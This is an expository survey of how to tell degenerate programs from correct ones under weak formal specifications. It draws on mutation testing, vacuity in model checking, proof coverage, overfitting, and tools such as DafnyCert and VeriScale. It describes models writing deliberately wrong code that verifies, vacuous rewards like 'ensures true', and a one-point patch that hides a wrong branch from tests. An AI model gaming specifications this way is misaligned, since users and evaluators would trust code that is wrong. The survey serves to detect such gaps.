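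Even a perfect measurement of description length would not separate the good programs from the bad ones. In any ordinary language, `result := 0` has the shortest description, followed by the farm-area formula, the insertion sort and the lookup table. The table comes last because its description must include a long list of arbitrary ladders. The degenerate programs are therefore at both ends of the ranking, so flagging only one end would miss some of them. Flagging both ends would still wrongly flag the parity program.

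It seems closer to what people mean to call a program trivial only in relation to its task, so that 0 is too simple for the ladder and exactly right for parity. But this requires a standard for how complex a solution has to be. If the specification sets the standard, `result := 0` is not too simple, because it is the simplest program that satisfies the ladder specification. If the intended function sets the standard, the criterion becomes extrinsic, and it still misses the lookup table, which is more complex than the intended function.

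### Default values as a search method

Triviality fails as a definition, but trivial programs are a good place to start looking for weak specifications because they are easy to generate and it is often easy to prove that they meet the specification.

Software testers used the idea before people applied it to verified code. In extreme mutation, a tool removes a method's whole body or replaces it with a fixed return value, then checks whether any test fails. *Descartes* (2018), which describes such a tool for Java, gives the example of a factorial method replaced by `return 0` or `return 1`. Using two values avoids a false alarm for a method that happens to be constant. No method can return both 0 and 1 for the same input, so if the tests pass with both values, they aren't checking the result.

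*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) applied the technique to 21 Java projects and found methods in all of them that the tests ran but did not check. The researchers went through 101 of these methods with the developers, who thought only 30 were worth testing further. The study excluded Java's `hashCode` methods from the start, because one that returns a constant still satisfies the rules for hash codes.

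*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) applies a similar search to verified code. A language model translates Dafny programs into Verus, and an "exploit model" then looks for simple, often trivial programs that satisfy each new specification, such as one that returns an empty array. If one verifies, the system discards the translation. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 579 pairs of specifications and exploits this way. The rule can also discard a good specification, since the simple program might be correct, as it is for parity. Each such mistake removes only one example when the aim is to filter training data.

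Silva and colleagues' tool, DafnyCert, avoids this mistake by also running the programs. It makes mutants, mechanically altered versions of the original program, and keeps those that still satisfy the specification. It then looks for an input on which a mutant and the original return different outputs. The mutant and that input together are a witness that the specification is permissive.

One of the tool's mutation operators, Vacuous Stub Replacement, replaces the whole method body with default values, which is how the tool found `result := 0` for the ladder. If d is the default output, the mutant satisfies the specification exactly when d belongs to A_S(x) for every allowed x. The mutant would also verify for parity, but no input would distinguish it from a correct original, so there would be no witness.

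Silva and colleagues compared the operators by running all of them on 491 methods from VeriEquivBench. They found witnesses for 404 methods, using 112,734 mutants. The table lists the most efficient combinations they found for different levels of coverage.

| Operators | Share of the 404 methods | Share of the mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Default values only | 73.3% | 0.6% |
| Default values, and swapping two elements | 82.2% | 1.0% |
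| Default values, and one older operator | 90.1% | 1.4% |
| Eight operators | 95.0% | 4.5% |
| Nine operators | 99.0% | 11.8% |
| Twelve operators | 100% | 22.7% |

Default values alone exposed about 296 of the 431 weak specifications in the sample, or 68.7%, with roughly 700 mutants. That is a very good result for so few mutants, though the 404 methods include only those where some operator succeeded.

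The main advantage of the new operators is that they require fewer mutants. Without them, the tool's older catalogue could still find witnesses for 394 of the 404 methods, but it needed at least 52.5% of the mutants to do so. With the new operators available, 8.0% was enough for the same coverage.

### What default values miss

A specification can rule out every trivial answer and still admit wrong ones. Default values left about 108 of the 404 methods without a witness. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) describes the same limitation in ordinary testing, where replacing whole methods requires far fewer mutants than changing individual instructions but is less precise at finding weaknesses.

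Several of the other operators Silva and colleagues added target particular gaps of this kind. One swaps the first two elements of a list, to expose specifications that fix the elements but not their order. For example, a sorting specification might require the output to contain exactly the input's elements but not require them to be sorted. A program that always returns the empty list fails this specification on any non-empty input, but a program that sorts the list and then swaps the first two elements passes, even though it turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3.

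Another operator replaces the first or last element of a collection with a default value, to catch specifications that fix only the length. The convolution task's specification had this weakness. For the inputs [1, 2] and [3, 4], it rejects an empty list because the length is wrong, but accepts [3, 10, 0] as well as the correct [3, 10, 8].

Two operators add 1 to an arithmetic expression or subtract 1 from it, which can expose loose bounds and off-by-one errors. For example, one version of Max requires only that the result be at least as large as both inputs. For inputs 3 and 5, returning 0 fails, but a program that finds the maximum and adds 1 returns 6 and passes.

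That last program always returns the wrong answer, but it gets past all four triviality tests as easily as a correct one would. Its output varies with both inputs, it is about as long as the correct program, its shortest description is only slightly longer, and it does all the work of finding the maximum.

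## Can a degenerate implementation be recognised by a vacuous proof?

A program that finds the maximum and adds 1 performs a real computation and is still wrong, so the fault may be easier to see in the proof than in the program. Of the four everyday words, "vacuous" has the longest formal history. It comes from model checking, a kind of verification in which a tool explores every state a finite model of a system can reach and checks whether a property holds.

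### Vacuity in model checking

The standard example is the property "every request is eventually acknowledged". In temporal logic, a notation for how things change over time, it reads

AG(req ⇒ AF ack)

where AG means "in every state the system can reach" and AF means "sooner or later, whatever happens next". Suppose the system never receives a request. Then req is false in every state, so the implication is true in every state and the property holds. It would hold even if the system had no way of acknowledging anything.

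Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, trace the formal definitions of this fault. Beatty and Bryant called it "antecedent failure" in 1994, because the condition before the arrow is never true. Beer and colleagues then extended the idea to any part of a formula. Let K be the model, φ the property and ψ a part that occurs once in φ, and write φ[ψ ← ψ′] for φ with ψ′ in place of ψ. Then φ is vacuous in ψ if, for every formula ψ′,

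K satisfies φ exactly when K satisfies φ[ψ ← ψ′].

When ψ occurs only once, it is enough to try the least favourable replacement instead of every formula. Replacing AF ack with "false" turns the property into "no request ever arrives". If this also holds, the original property held vacuously. If it doesn't, some run contains a request, and the original property held only because of the acknowledgement.

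Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

### Making the definition robust

In 2003 Armoni and colleagues showed that the definition gives strange results when a part occurs more than once. One of their examples is

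AG((AX p) ∨ (AX ¬p))

where AX means "in every possible next state". The property states that the next value of p is always settled in advance. Take a model with a single state that leads only to itself. Any formula has a settled value in the only next state, so any formula can take the place of p and the property still holds. It therefore counts as vacuous in p, although p is all it is about.

Suppose we now add an unrelated component with a signal q that may be on or off in the next state. The original property still holds, but replacing p with q makes it false. The property is therefore no longer vacuous, although the new component does not affect p.

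Even adding an operator to the logic can change whether a property is vacuous. Suppose p is true at the start and never again, and the property is "if q holds at the next step, it also holds at the step after that". The future looks the same from both of those steps, so no formula about the future can distinguish them. The property therefore holds whichever such formula replaces q, which makes it vacuous in q. But if the logic gains an operator for "one step ago", the formula "p held one step ago" is true at the first of these steps and false at the second, so the same property of the same system is no longer vacuous.

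These cases violate the requirement that harmless rewrites not change the verdict. Gurfinkel and Chechik fix this with a definition they call bisimulation vacuity. It replaces ψ with arbitrary sets of states, where the original definition used formulas, so the verdict doesn't depend on what the logic can express. It also adds the requirement that the property keep its truth value in every model bisimilar to K, meaning that the two models match each other's behavior step by step.

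The single-state model, for instance, is bisimilar to a model with two copies of the state, each with transitions to both. If p is true in one copy and false in the other, its next value is no longer determined, so the property fails. The property is therefore not vacuous in p, with or without the unrelated component.

Deciding bisimulation vacuity can take exponential time in the size of the problem. But when ψ occurs only once, the new definition agrees with the original, and two ordinary model-checking runs are enough. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* drops the system from the definition. It calls a specification inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to a simpler mutation of itself, and proves that this happens exactly when every system satisfies the specification vacuously.

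So vacuity, unlike triviality, has a precise, intrinsic definition that harmless changes don't affect. But this doesn't yet make vacuity a definition of a degenerate implementation.

### Using vacuity to judge an implementation

The environment caused the vacuity in the request example, but the system can also cause it. A system that sends acknowledgements forever, whether or not it receives requests, satisfies the property with anything in place of req. A synthesis tool, which builds a system automatically from a specification, may well produce this system because it is so small. To rule it out, one can also require at least one run in which both the requests and the acknowledgements stop. This uses vacuity to choose between systems that satisfy the same specification, which is close to what a definition of a degenerate implementation would have to do.

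The idea even works on one of the recorded cases. The flawed sorting specification required, for every x,

x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1)

and a model satisfied it by always returning the empty list. In an empty list every count is 0, so the right-hand side is false whatever stands in place of "x ∈ l". The program therefore satisfies the specification vacuously in "x ∈ l", which is the only part that mentions the input. A program that sorts the list and removes duplicates does not. If "false" takes the place of "x ∈ l", the equivalence fails for every element it returns. Vacuity separates the two programs here without any evidence of intent.

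However, the test misses a slightly less trivial program that returns only the first element of the list, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 3. The result is sorted, and its one element comes from l and appears once. The equivalence would fail if "false" replaced "x ∈ l", so this program satisfies the specification non-vacuously, but it is just as useless for sorting.

Correct programs can also fail the test. A specification for Stone Game might require the output to be true if Alice can force a win, and false if she can't. She always can, so the second condition never applies to an allowed input. Every correct program satisfies it vacuously, including the long one that reads all the piles.

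### Contradictory assumptions and the "assert false" probe

In Dafny and Lean, the simplest vacuous proof has a precondition that no input can meet. The guarantee applies only to inputs that meet the precondition, so if there are none, every program satisfies it. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) shows a Dafny method with the postcondition 2 == 3 that verifies because its precondition contradicts itself.

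A contradiction can also enter through a method that someone has specified but not yet written. Dafny's documentation has an example along these lines:

```
method Find(s: seq<int>, x: int, lo: int, hi: int) returns (i: int)
  requires 0 <= lo < |s| && 0 <= hi < |s|
  ensures lo < i < hi

method Caller() {
  var s := [42, 43];
  var i := Find(s, 43, 0, 1);
  assert s[i] == 42;
}
```

The call searches for 43, and Dafny proves that the element found is 42. No integer lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the postcondition of `Find` is false for this call. Dafny assumes it anyway, and anything follows from a false assumption. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) uses a version in which Dafny proves that the element is 45, which isn't in the list.

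This can happen only because `Find` has no body. Dafny would reject any body, since none could return a suitable `i` for neighbouring positions. Such contradictions come from what the verifier assumes without proof, such as preconditions, axioms and unwritten code.

The usual way to look for vacuous proofs is to insert the statement `assert false` and run the verifier again. If the verifier can prove "false" at some point in the program, either the assumptions there contradict each other or execution can never reach that point. Several verification tools automate this check, called "smoke testing", but it tends to produce many warnings. On one industrial project, Tomb and Joshi got 2,897 warnings from the version built into Boogie, the language that Dafny translates programs into before verifying them. Their own method, described below, gave 78.

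If the probe succeeds, something is wrong or unreachable, but if it fails, the assumptions may still be contradictory. Suppose a precondition requires positive integers with a³ + b³ = c³. No such integers exist, but an automatic solver probably wouldn't find the proof, so the probe would miss the contradiction. Silva and colleagues, whose tool DafnyCert runs this probe before it accepts a specification as determinate, acknowledge the gap and assume that preconditions which pass can be met. Finding one concrete input that meets the precondition would make that assumption unnecessary.

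### Specifications that exclude nothing

A postcondition that every output meets is the counterpart of a precondition that no input can meet. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to deal with both in *SpecRL*, where they trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. A model's answer earned 0.05 points if it contained usable code, another 0.15 if the code compiled and another 0.30 if it verified. It could earn up to 0.50 more, depending on how many wrong outputs the specification rejected.

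Under this scheme, `ensures true` would get 0.50 points because any program satisfies it, while a meaningful specification that Dafny failed to prove would get 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero points for vacuous annotations, with `ensures true` and `requires false` as their examples.

That is a sensible safeguard for training, but it is a list of banned forms rather than a definition. A filter that looked for those two phrases would miss `ensures result == result` and `requires x < x`, which are equivalent to them. The strict definition of "vacuous" in *VerusEval* covers all four.

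Even under the strict definition, whether a postcondition is vacuous can depend on the method's return type. The answer to Cowbell Packing, `result := 0`, has to satisfy only `result >= 0`. If the method returns an integer, this postcondition is not vacuous, because it excludes −1. If the method returns a `nat`, Dafny's type for non-negative integers, the same postcondition excludes nothing and is vacuous. Yet both versions allow exactly the same outputs, and neither describes the task better than the other.

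### Proof coverage

The definition from model checking asks which parts of a property could change without affecting the verdict. One can ask the same about a program. Tomb and Joshi call a statement or clause covered if some change to it could make verification fail, and uncovered if it could change in any way without that happening. What an uncovered element means depends on what it is:

- An uncovered goal, such as a postcondition, has a vacuous proof.
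- An uncovered assumption, such as a precondition, is unnecessary.
- An uncovered line of code is either unreachable or unconstrained by the specification.

Changing every element in turn and verifying again would be slow, so Tomb and Joshi extract the information from a single proof. When the solver proves that no values violate a goal, it can return an "unsatisfiable core", a subset of the facts that is enough to rule out a violation. Tomb and Joshi label each statement and clause, and count an element as covered if its label appears in the core. In the `Caller` example, the contradiction from `Find` rules out a violation by itself, so the core doesn't contain the assertion that the element is 42. Dafny can then warn that it proved the assertion from contradictory assumptions.

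A binary search in Dafny's documentation illustrates unconstrained code. It has no postcondition, so Dafny checks only that the program stops and never reads outside the array. That check depends on how the program calculates the middle position, but not on the two `return` statements, either of which could return any number. If the programmer adds a precondition that the array is sorted, Dafny reports it as unnecessary, since the search stays inside the array either way.

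Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on four large bodies of Dafny code and got 707 warnings. About three-quarters concerned assumptions or assertions that the proofs did not need. The most serious discovery was a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny itself generates. It accounted for 69 warnings in one project, and Dafny's developers have since fixed it.

The core only approximates the definition. Suppose a method has two preconditions, x >= 1 and x >= 2, returns x, and has the postcondition that the result is at least 1. Changing either precondition alone can't make the proof fail, because the other is sufficient, so by the definition both are uncovered. But the core must contain at least one of them, and which one may depend on the solver. Cores can also include facts that are unnecessary for the proof, and coverage then misses a real gap.

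### Full coverage with the wrong output

Coverage doesn't catch `result := 0` either. In Cowbell Packing the line is covered, because changing it to `result := -1` would make verification fail. The postcondition is also covered. Dafny might warn that the precondition is unnecessary, since 0 is non-negative for any input. But if the parity task restricts n to non-negative numbers, the correct program there would get the same warning, because n(n + 1) is even for negative n too.

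ProofPulse, a tool built on this analysis, applies a stricter rule. It separates lines that help to prove a postcondition from lines that matter only for secondary checks, such as array bounds. It classifies a specification as strong if the proofs use every postcondition and every line of the body helps to prove a postcondition. Cowbell Packing's specification is strong by this rule when the program is `result := 0`.

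The ladder task shows how this rule can mislead. The original program measures the gap below each rung and, if the gap is larger than the longest step, dist, adds (gap − 1)/dist to the total. Dafny's proof that the total is non-negative depends on the comparison and the formula, but it holds for any gap. The lines that measure the gap are therefore unconstrained, and the rule should classify the specification as weak. If `result := 0` replaces the program, every line is necessary and the same specification counts as strong. Degenerate programs often do no more than the specification requires, and such programs get the best possible coverage.

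Silva, Martins and Mendes acknowledge that coverage cannot show whether a specification captures the intent. They compared ProofPulse with human judgements of programs from Dafny-Synthesis, a benchmark of tasks solved by language models. Silva and colleagues later ran ProofPulse on a larger set, including 218 methods from that benchmark. For every method there, a certificate shows whether the specification is determinate or permissive.

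| ProofPulse's label | Correct label | Human judgements | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 184 | 412 |
| Strong | Weak | 21 | 393 |
| Weak | Weak | 13 | 2,873 |
| Weak | Strong | 0 | 167 |

In the first comparison, 184 of the 205 specifications that ProofPulse called strong really were, or 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 84% of all the specifications were strong, and ProofPulse recognised only 13 of the 34 weak ones. In the second comparison most specifications were weak, and the label "strong" was right for only 412 of 805, or 51%. The other 393 admitted more than one output even though the proof used every line. (The two comparisons don't measure quite the same thing, since the human judges considered the intended task and the certificates do not.)

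The label "weak" was much more reliable, at 95%. An unused line is good evidence that the specification leaves something open, so coverage is useful for reviewing specifications. An unused line is much weaker evidence against the program. Dafny's documentation notes that people often leave code unspecified on purpose, for example when they only want to prove that a program won't crash. Adding a line that logs progress to a correct sorting program would lower its coverage without changing the list it returns, because the line contributes nothing to a proof about the result.

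## Can a degenerate implementation be recognised by failing on unseen inputs?

Perhaps a degenerate implementation should be defined as a program that fails on some input nobody has tried, regardless of how the program and its proof look.

Reviewers of ordinary software tests use a technique called Devil's Advocate to look for inputs that the tests miss. The reviewer deliberately writes wrong code that passes all the tests. If this is easy, the tests are too weak.

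In a worked example from 2019, a program for a restaurant with 10 seats should accept a booking if the seats already reserved plus the new party do not exceed the capacity. The wrong code `return reservedSeats != 7` passes all four tests in the top rows of this table but fails on the two inputs below them.

| Seats reserved | New party | Tested | Right answer | `reservedSeats != 7` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
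| 0 | 4 | yes | accept | accept |
| 0 | 10 | yes | accept | accept |
| 4 | 4 | yes | accept | accept |
| 7 | 4 | yes | refuse | refuse |
| 7 | 2 | no | accept | refuse |
| 9 | 4 | no | refuse | accept |

The reviewer then adds tests that this code fails and tries again. One later attempt compares the total with 10 instead of the restaurant's capacity, and another counts only the first existing reservation. The last attempt is the correct program with an extra line that accepts any party of exactly 3,953,911 people. Even 100,000 random tests would probably not include a party of that size. The technique has no rule for when to stop, so the reviewer has to judge when the wrong code has become too contrived to worry about.

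`reservedSeats != 7` passes the four tests, so the tests alone don't make it wrong. The reviewer calls it wrong because they know the capacity rule, which is also the source of the "right answer" column for the two untested rows.

### Overfitting relative to an answer key

This is what people usually mean by an overfitted program. To define it, let T be the set of inputs that someone has checked, and let K be an answer key that gives the set K(x) of right outputs for each allowed input x. M overfits T relative to K when

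M(x) ∈ K(x) for every x in T, and

M(x) ∉ K(x) for some allowed x outside T.

The definition depends only on a program's outputs, not on how the program came about. It therefore covers both an accidental off-by-one error that the tests missed and a program that someone wrote to pass the tests without being correct. Harmless rewrites of the code don't change whether it meets the definition. But applying the definition requires someone to specify K first.

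An intrinsic criterion could use only the specification itself as its key, so K(x) = A_S(x). No verified program can overfit under this key, because verification means that M(x) belongs to A_S(x) for every allowed x. The answer to Cowbell Packing, `result := 0`, therefore counts as correct on both seen and unseen inputs.

A model may have no better guide to a program's purpose than the specification. In Ma and colleagues' code-generation tasks, nothing else states what the program is for.

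### Overfitting in program synthesis

Researchers in program synthesis do use the specification to decide which outputs are correct. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) study tools in which a learner proposes an expression that fits the examples it has so far. A verifier either proves that the expression meets the specification or returns a counterexample (an input on which the expression is wrong) together with a correct output. The learner adds this pair to its examples and tries again.

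A grammar limits which expressions the learner may propose. For a specification S, a grammar E and a set of examples Z, Padhi and colleagues define the "potential for overfitting" as

Ω = the number of expressions in E that agree with every example in Z but do not satisfy S.

Suppose there are three possible inputs and two possible outputs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. If the grammar has one expression for each function and the specification allows only one of them, Ω starts at 7. It falls to 3 after one example, to 1 after two and to 0 after three. If the grammar contains only the two constant functions, and one of those is correct, a single example brings Ω to 0.

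A richer grammar can never lower Ω for the same examples, since it keeps all the old wrong expressions and may add new ones. But a small grammar may not contain a correct expression at all. Padhi and colleagues turn this trade-off into a "no-free-lunch" theorem. Let X be the set of inputs and Y the set of outputs, both finite, and let m be smaller than |X|. Suppose the grammar can express more than

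Σ |X|! · |Y|^i / (|X| − i)!, summed from i = 0 to m,

different functions. Then for every learner there is a solvable problem that it cannot solve with m counterexamples or fewer, however helpful the verifier's choice of counterexamples.

The proof is a counting argument, which the small example above illustrates. With m = 1, the sum is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. The learner is deterministic, so its proposal depends only on the counterexamples it has seen. It may have seen none, or one of the six possible input-output pairs, so it can propose at most seven functions, but the grammar has eight. The learner therefore fails on a specification that requires a function it never proposes, although a different learner could solve the same problem by proposing that function first.

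Padhi and colleagues also measured the effect on 180 problems that required a loop invariant. On one of them, their tool needed 19 rounds with a grammar of simple comparisons and 88 with one that allowed arbitrary integer arithmetic. Overfitting only partly explained why richer grammars slowed the tool down. In 67% of the slowdowns, the number of rounds stayed the same, which points to the larger search space as the cause. In 27%, the number rose.

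In this setting, overfitting wastes time but does not produce a bad final program, because the verifier rejects every expression that breaks the specification. Padhi and colleagues note that their definition does not apply when the specification is just a list of examples, since every program that matches the examples is then correct. The ladder specification is similar, since a synthesis tool that returned 0 would have solved the problem it was given.

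### A reference program as the key

To call such a program wrong, one needs a key that is stricter than the specification. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, take theirs from a reference implementation and use it to build larger test suites for VERINA, the benchmark of Lean tasks. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex proposes 40 inputs for a task, and a program makes more by randomly changing them.
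2. The benchmark's own precondition separates valid inputs from invalid ones. The reference implementation supplies the expected output for each valid input.
3. Six other language models write specifications for the task.
4. GPT-5.3-Codex looks for gaps in these specifications and writes up to five wrong programs to exploit each one.
5. The pipeline runs the wrong programs on the valid inputs. It keeps an output if the generated postcondition accepts it but the reference implementation returns something else.

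The instructions for step 4 tell the model to "write degenerate code" but don't define the term. They suggest returning a constant, returning the input unchanged, inventing a list of the right length or deleting everything. They forbid new axioms and redefined equality, which would alter the task. The outputs must be wrong according to the English description of the problem, so the model needs evidence of what the code is meant to do before it can write a degenerate version. If the model finds no gap in the benchmark's own specification, the pipeline removes conditions from that specification until there is one.

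The kept outputs serve as negative tests, because a good specification should reject them. A single wrong output that the postcondition accepts shows that the specification has a gap at that input, so the pipeline doesn't have to prove that a wrong program satisfies the specification on every input.

The wrong programs can also help choose which test inputs to keep. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with insertion sort and seven wrong programs. The middle column of the table gives the outputs for their test input, and the last column adds another input for comparison.

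| Wrong program | Output for [0, −1, −2, −3, −4] | Output for [3, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | [−4, −3, −2, −1, 0] (correct) | [2, 1, 3] |
| Repeat the first element | [0, 0, 0, 0, 0] | [3, 3, 3] |
| Return only zeros | [0, 0, 0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 0] |
| Count up from 0 | [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] | [0, 1, 2] |
| Return the empty list | [] | [] |
| Return the list unchanged | [0, −1, −2, −3, −4] | [3, 1, 2] |
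| Keep only the first element | [0] | [3] |

Six of the seven programs fail on their input. List reversal passes because the input is in descending order, so reversing it sorts it. All seven fail on [3, 1, 2], but passing on that input still doesn't show that a program can sort. A program that sorts every list except [8, 6, 7], which it returns unchanged, passes on both inputs.

The seven programs would satisfy different incomplete specifications. The program that reverses the list and the one that returns it unchanged would both satisfy a specification that requires only that the output have the same elements as the input. The other five always return sorted lists, so they would satisfy one that requires only the right order.

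The full process enlarged the test suites considerably. These are the average numbers of cases per task, where VerinaLite is a reduced version of VerinaPlus:

| Benchmark | Valid inputs with expected outputs | Wrong outputs | Invalid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 5.9 | 12.7 | 0.65 |
| VerinaPlus | 370 | 1,114 | 119 |
| VerinaLite | 52 | 202 | 16 |

In May 2026, Bai and colleagues reported results for eight models, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. Its score for writing specifications fell from 68.78% on VERINA to 44.44% on VerinaPlus, and its score for writing code fell from 96.83% to 86.24%. The other models' scores fell too. Evidently, many specifications and some programs had passed the original handful of tests despite being wrong on other inputs.

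The larger test suites also reduced the uncertainty in the scores. Lean cannot always determine whether a specification accepts a test case, so some scores are known only as a range. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, this range was 64.55% to 77.78% on the original tests and 45.50% to 50.26% on the larger ones.

### How far to trust the key

All these scores depend on the reference programs, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. If a reference program has a bug, a correct output counts as wrong. This is a risk with VERINA, since Sosso and colleagues' agents found mistakes in some of its reference programs.

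Even a correct reference program can mislead, because it returns only one output per input. Suppose a task asks for a shortest list from the collection [1], [2] and [3, 4]. Both [1] and [2] are correct. If the reference returns [1], the rule in step 5 would label [2] wrong, and a good specification would score lower for accepting it.

*VerusEval*, which tests model-written specifications in Verus, avoids this problem by also using a reference specification and counting an output as wrong only if the reference rejects it. Its example task is also to return a shortest list from a collection. One model's specification fixed the length of the result but did not require the result to come from the collection. Given a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9], which the reference rejects.

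However, the reference specifications also have faults. The researchers screened all 762, picked out 61 for review and labelled 36 of those as probably defective. One reference lacked a guarantee it should have had, and 11 model-written specifications had failed the comparison with it. After the researchers repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it.

Huang and colleagues also use a program as the answer key, since they derive the wrong outputs for their training reward from runs of the existing Dafny program. This suits their purpose of describing what a given program does, but it would not reveal a fault in that program, because the program's own outputs count as correct.

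A key can therefore be a program, a specification or a person's judgement, and someone has to decide to trust it. In the ladder task, using `result := 0` as the key instead of the original program would reverse the verdict on both programs.

### The one-point patch

Even with a perfect answer key, tests can only find a wrong program if they include an input on which it is wrong. A simple construction shows how few such inputs there can be.

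Let M be any program that satisfies S. Suppose that for some allowed input x₀ the specification admits a bad output y₀, meaning one that the key rejects. Define a new program M′ as follows:

M′(x) = y₀ if x = x₀

M′(x) = M(x) otherwise

M′ satisfies S as well. On x₀ it returns y₀, which S admits by assumption. On every other allowed input it returns the same output as M, which S admits because M satisfies S. For example, Dafny should accept this version of Max under the weak specification that the result be at least as large as both inputs:

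```
method Max(a: nat, b: nat) returns (result: nat)
  ensures result >= a
  ensures result >= b
{
  if a == 3953 && b == 11 { return 5000; }
  if a > b { return a; } else { return b; }
}
```

The program returns the maximum of every pair except (3953, 11). It is longer than the correct program, and its output depends on both inputs. It gets the same results as the correct program on any test suite that omits that pair, however large the suite is.

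Random testing hardly helps. If a and b were 32-bit integers, there would be 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A million random tests would have roughly a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including the right one.

The construction works for any specification of the form used here, as long as the language can compare inputs and write down x₀ and y₀. Conversely, if the key accepts every output that S admits, no verified program can return a bad one. So, provided at least one program satisfies S, a verified program with a wrong output exists exactly when S admits a bad output for some allowed input. Each wrong output that VeriScale keeps is a bad output of this kind, and anyone with a verified program for the flawed specification could patch the program to return it.

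A reviewer who reads the code would probably notice the odd branch, but correct programs have odd branches too. A leap-year program needs one for years divisible by 100 and another for years divisible by 400, and these would look just as arbitrary to someone who didn't know the calendar rules.

Comparing the outputs of M and M′ doesn't help either. They differ only at x₀, so each can be described as the other with one output changed. Without a key that gives the correct output at x₀, the comparison can't show which program is wrong.

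### How wrong a degenerate program has to be

One may object that the patched Max isn't degenerate at all, since it is correct almost everywhere and looks more like a program with a bug or a hidden trap. "Missing the point" suggests something closer to `result := 0`. Yet the definition of overfitting treats them alike, because it asks only whether some untested input gets a wrong answer. (And `result := 0` is right on some ladders, namely those that are already climbable.)

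A definition could require a degenerate program to be wrong on a large share of inputs, but that share depends on how one weights the inputs. Most ladder tasks have infinitely many inputs, which cannot all have the same positive probability. Weights based on how often people will use each input add information about the program's purpose that the specification doesn't contain.

Wrong programs often fail on many inputs, so a few extra tests expose them. Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, found that two withheld cases per task caught 79 of 85 deliberately wrong Verus programs. Held-out tests would also catch the ladder lookup table, and the one-point patch is not a good reason to dismiss them.

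But tests do miss gaps that are less contrived. *VerusEval* measured this by taking specifications that were equivalent to their references and changing them in known ways. In 415 cases the change weakened the postcondition, either by deleting a condition or by loosening a comparison. The test suites missed 76 of these changes (18%). They missed 58 of the 224 deleted conditions (26%) and 18 of the 191 loosened comparisons (9%). The suites averaged about 15 test cases per task, so larger ones might do better.

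Finite tests can be conclusive if the possible programs are limited enough. If every candidate has the form result := p · x + q for fixed numbers p and q, two tests with different values of x determine both numbers and hence the whole function. The one-point patch is impossible in such a language because the extra branch can't be written. Padhi and colleagues describe the same effect with their grammars. Dafny and Lean allow the branch, so tests can rule out every patch there only if they cover every input for which the specification permits a bad output.

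### Plus and quus

A puzzle in philosophy has almost the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents it as Saul Kripke set it out in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

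quus(a, b) = a + b if a and b are both less than 57

quus(a, b) = 5 otherwise

If that is what you meant, the right answer is 5. Every sum you have ever done agrees with both functions, so your past answers cannot settle which one you were using. Infinitely many other functions also agree with those answers.

The sceptic can still challenge you if you say you learned a general rule for adding rather than a list of sums, by giving the words of the rule a deviant reading too. Kripke also argues that even if addition is the simpler hypothesis, its simplicity does not establish what you meant.

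Past sums are like a test suite, and quus is like a program that passes all of it. A formal specification can do something that the past sums cannot, because it covers every input. Take a Dafny method with this postcondition:

```
ensures result == a + b
```

A program that computes quus fails to verify. For a = 68 and b = 57 it returns 5, and the verifier would have to prove that 5 == 125. Nobody has to think of testing that pair. The sceptic cannot save the program by reinterpreting the symbol `+` either, since Dafny fixes its meaning as ordinary addition. (Whether the designer meant addition when they typed `+` is a separate matter, which the verifier does not examine.)

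However, a specification can apply to every input and still leave quus in place. Consider this postcondition:

```
ensures a < 57 && b < 57 ==> result == a + b
```

A specification for addition might accept any result when either number is 57 or more. Dafny checks the implementation against that specification for all pairs of numbers, but both addition and quus, which returns the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, satisfy it. To rule out every function other than addition, the specification must require the sum for every pair.

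## Does it help to require that a specification admit only one answer?

The postcondition `result == a + b` rules out quus because it allows only one output for each pair of numbers. That suggests judging the specification instead of the program. If a specification allows only one output for each input, a program cannot satisfy it by returning a bad choice from several acceptable outputs.

Determinacy is also an intrinsic criterion. It depends only on the allowed inputs and the sets A_S(x), so harmless rewrites can't change whether a specification meets it.

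### Checking whether a specification leaves a choice

Zeng and colleagues use Dafny itself to test for this. Here is their check for the version of Max whose only postcondition is that the result be at least as large as a, with comments added:

```
method Check_Max_Spec(a: int, b: int) returns (max: int)
{
  max := *;                 // any integer at all
  assume max >= a;          // that the postcondition accepts
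  var value := Max(a, b);
  assert value == max;
}
```

Dafny checks the call using only the specification of Max, not its body, and the specification guarantees only that `value` and `max` are each at least a. The assertion on the last line therefore holds only if any two outputs that the specification admits for the same inputs are equal. For a = 3 and b = 5, `value` could be 3 and `max` could be 4, so the check fails even when the body of Max is correct.

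With the full postcondition, the only admitted output is the maximum, so `value` and `max` must be equal and the check succeeds.

If Dafny proves that a specification allows only one answer, that result is reliable, but a failed attempt may only mean that Dafny did not find a proof. Confirming that the specification allows more than one answer requires separate evidence.

### Two kinds of certificate

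Silva and colleagues designed DafnyCert to provide evidence for either verdict. They define four kinds of specification, where X_P is the set of inputs that meet the precondition:

| Kind | Definition |
|---|---|
| Determinate | X_P is not empty, and A_S(x) has exactly one member for every x in X_P |
| Permissive | A_S(x) has more than one member for some x in X_P |
| Vacuous | X_P is empty |
| Infeasible | A_S(x) is empty for some x in X_P |

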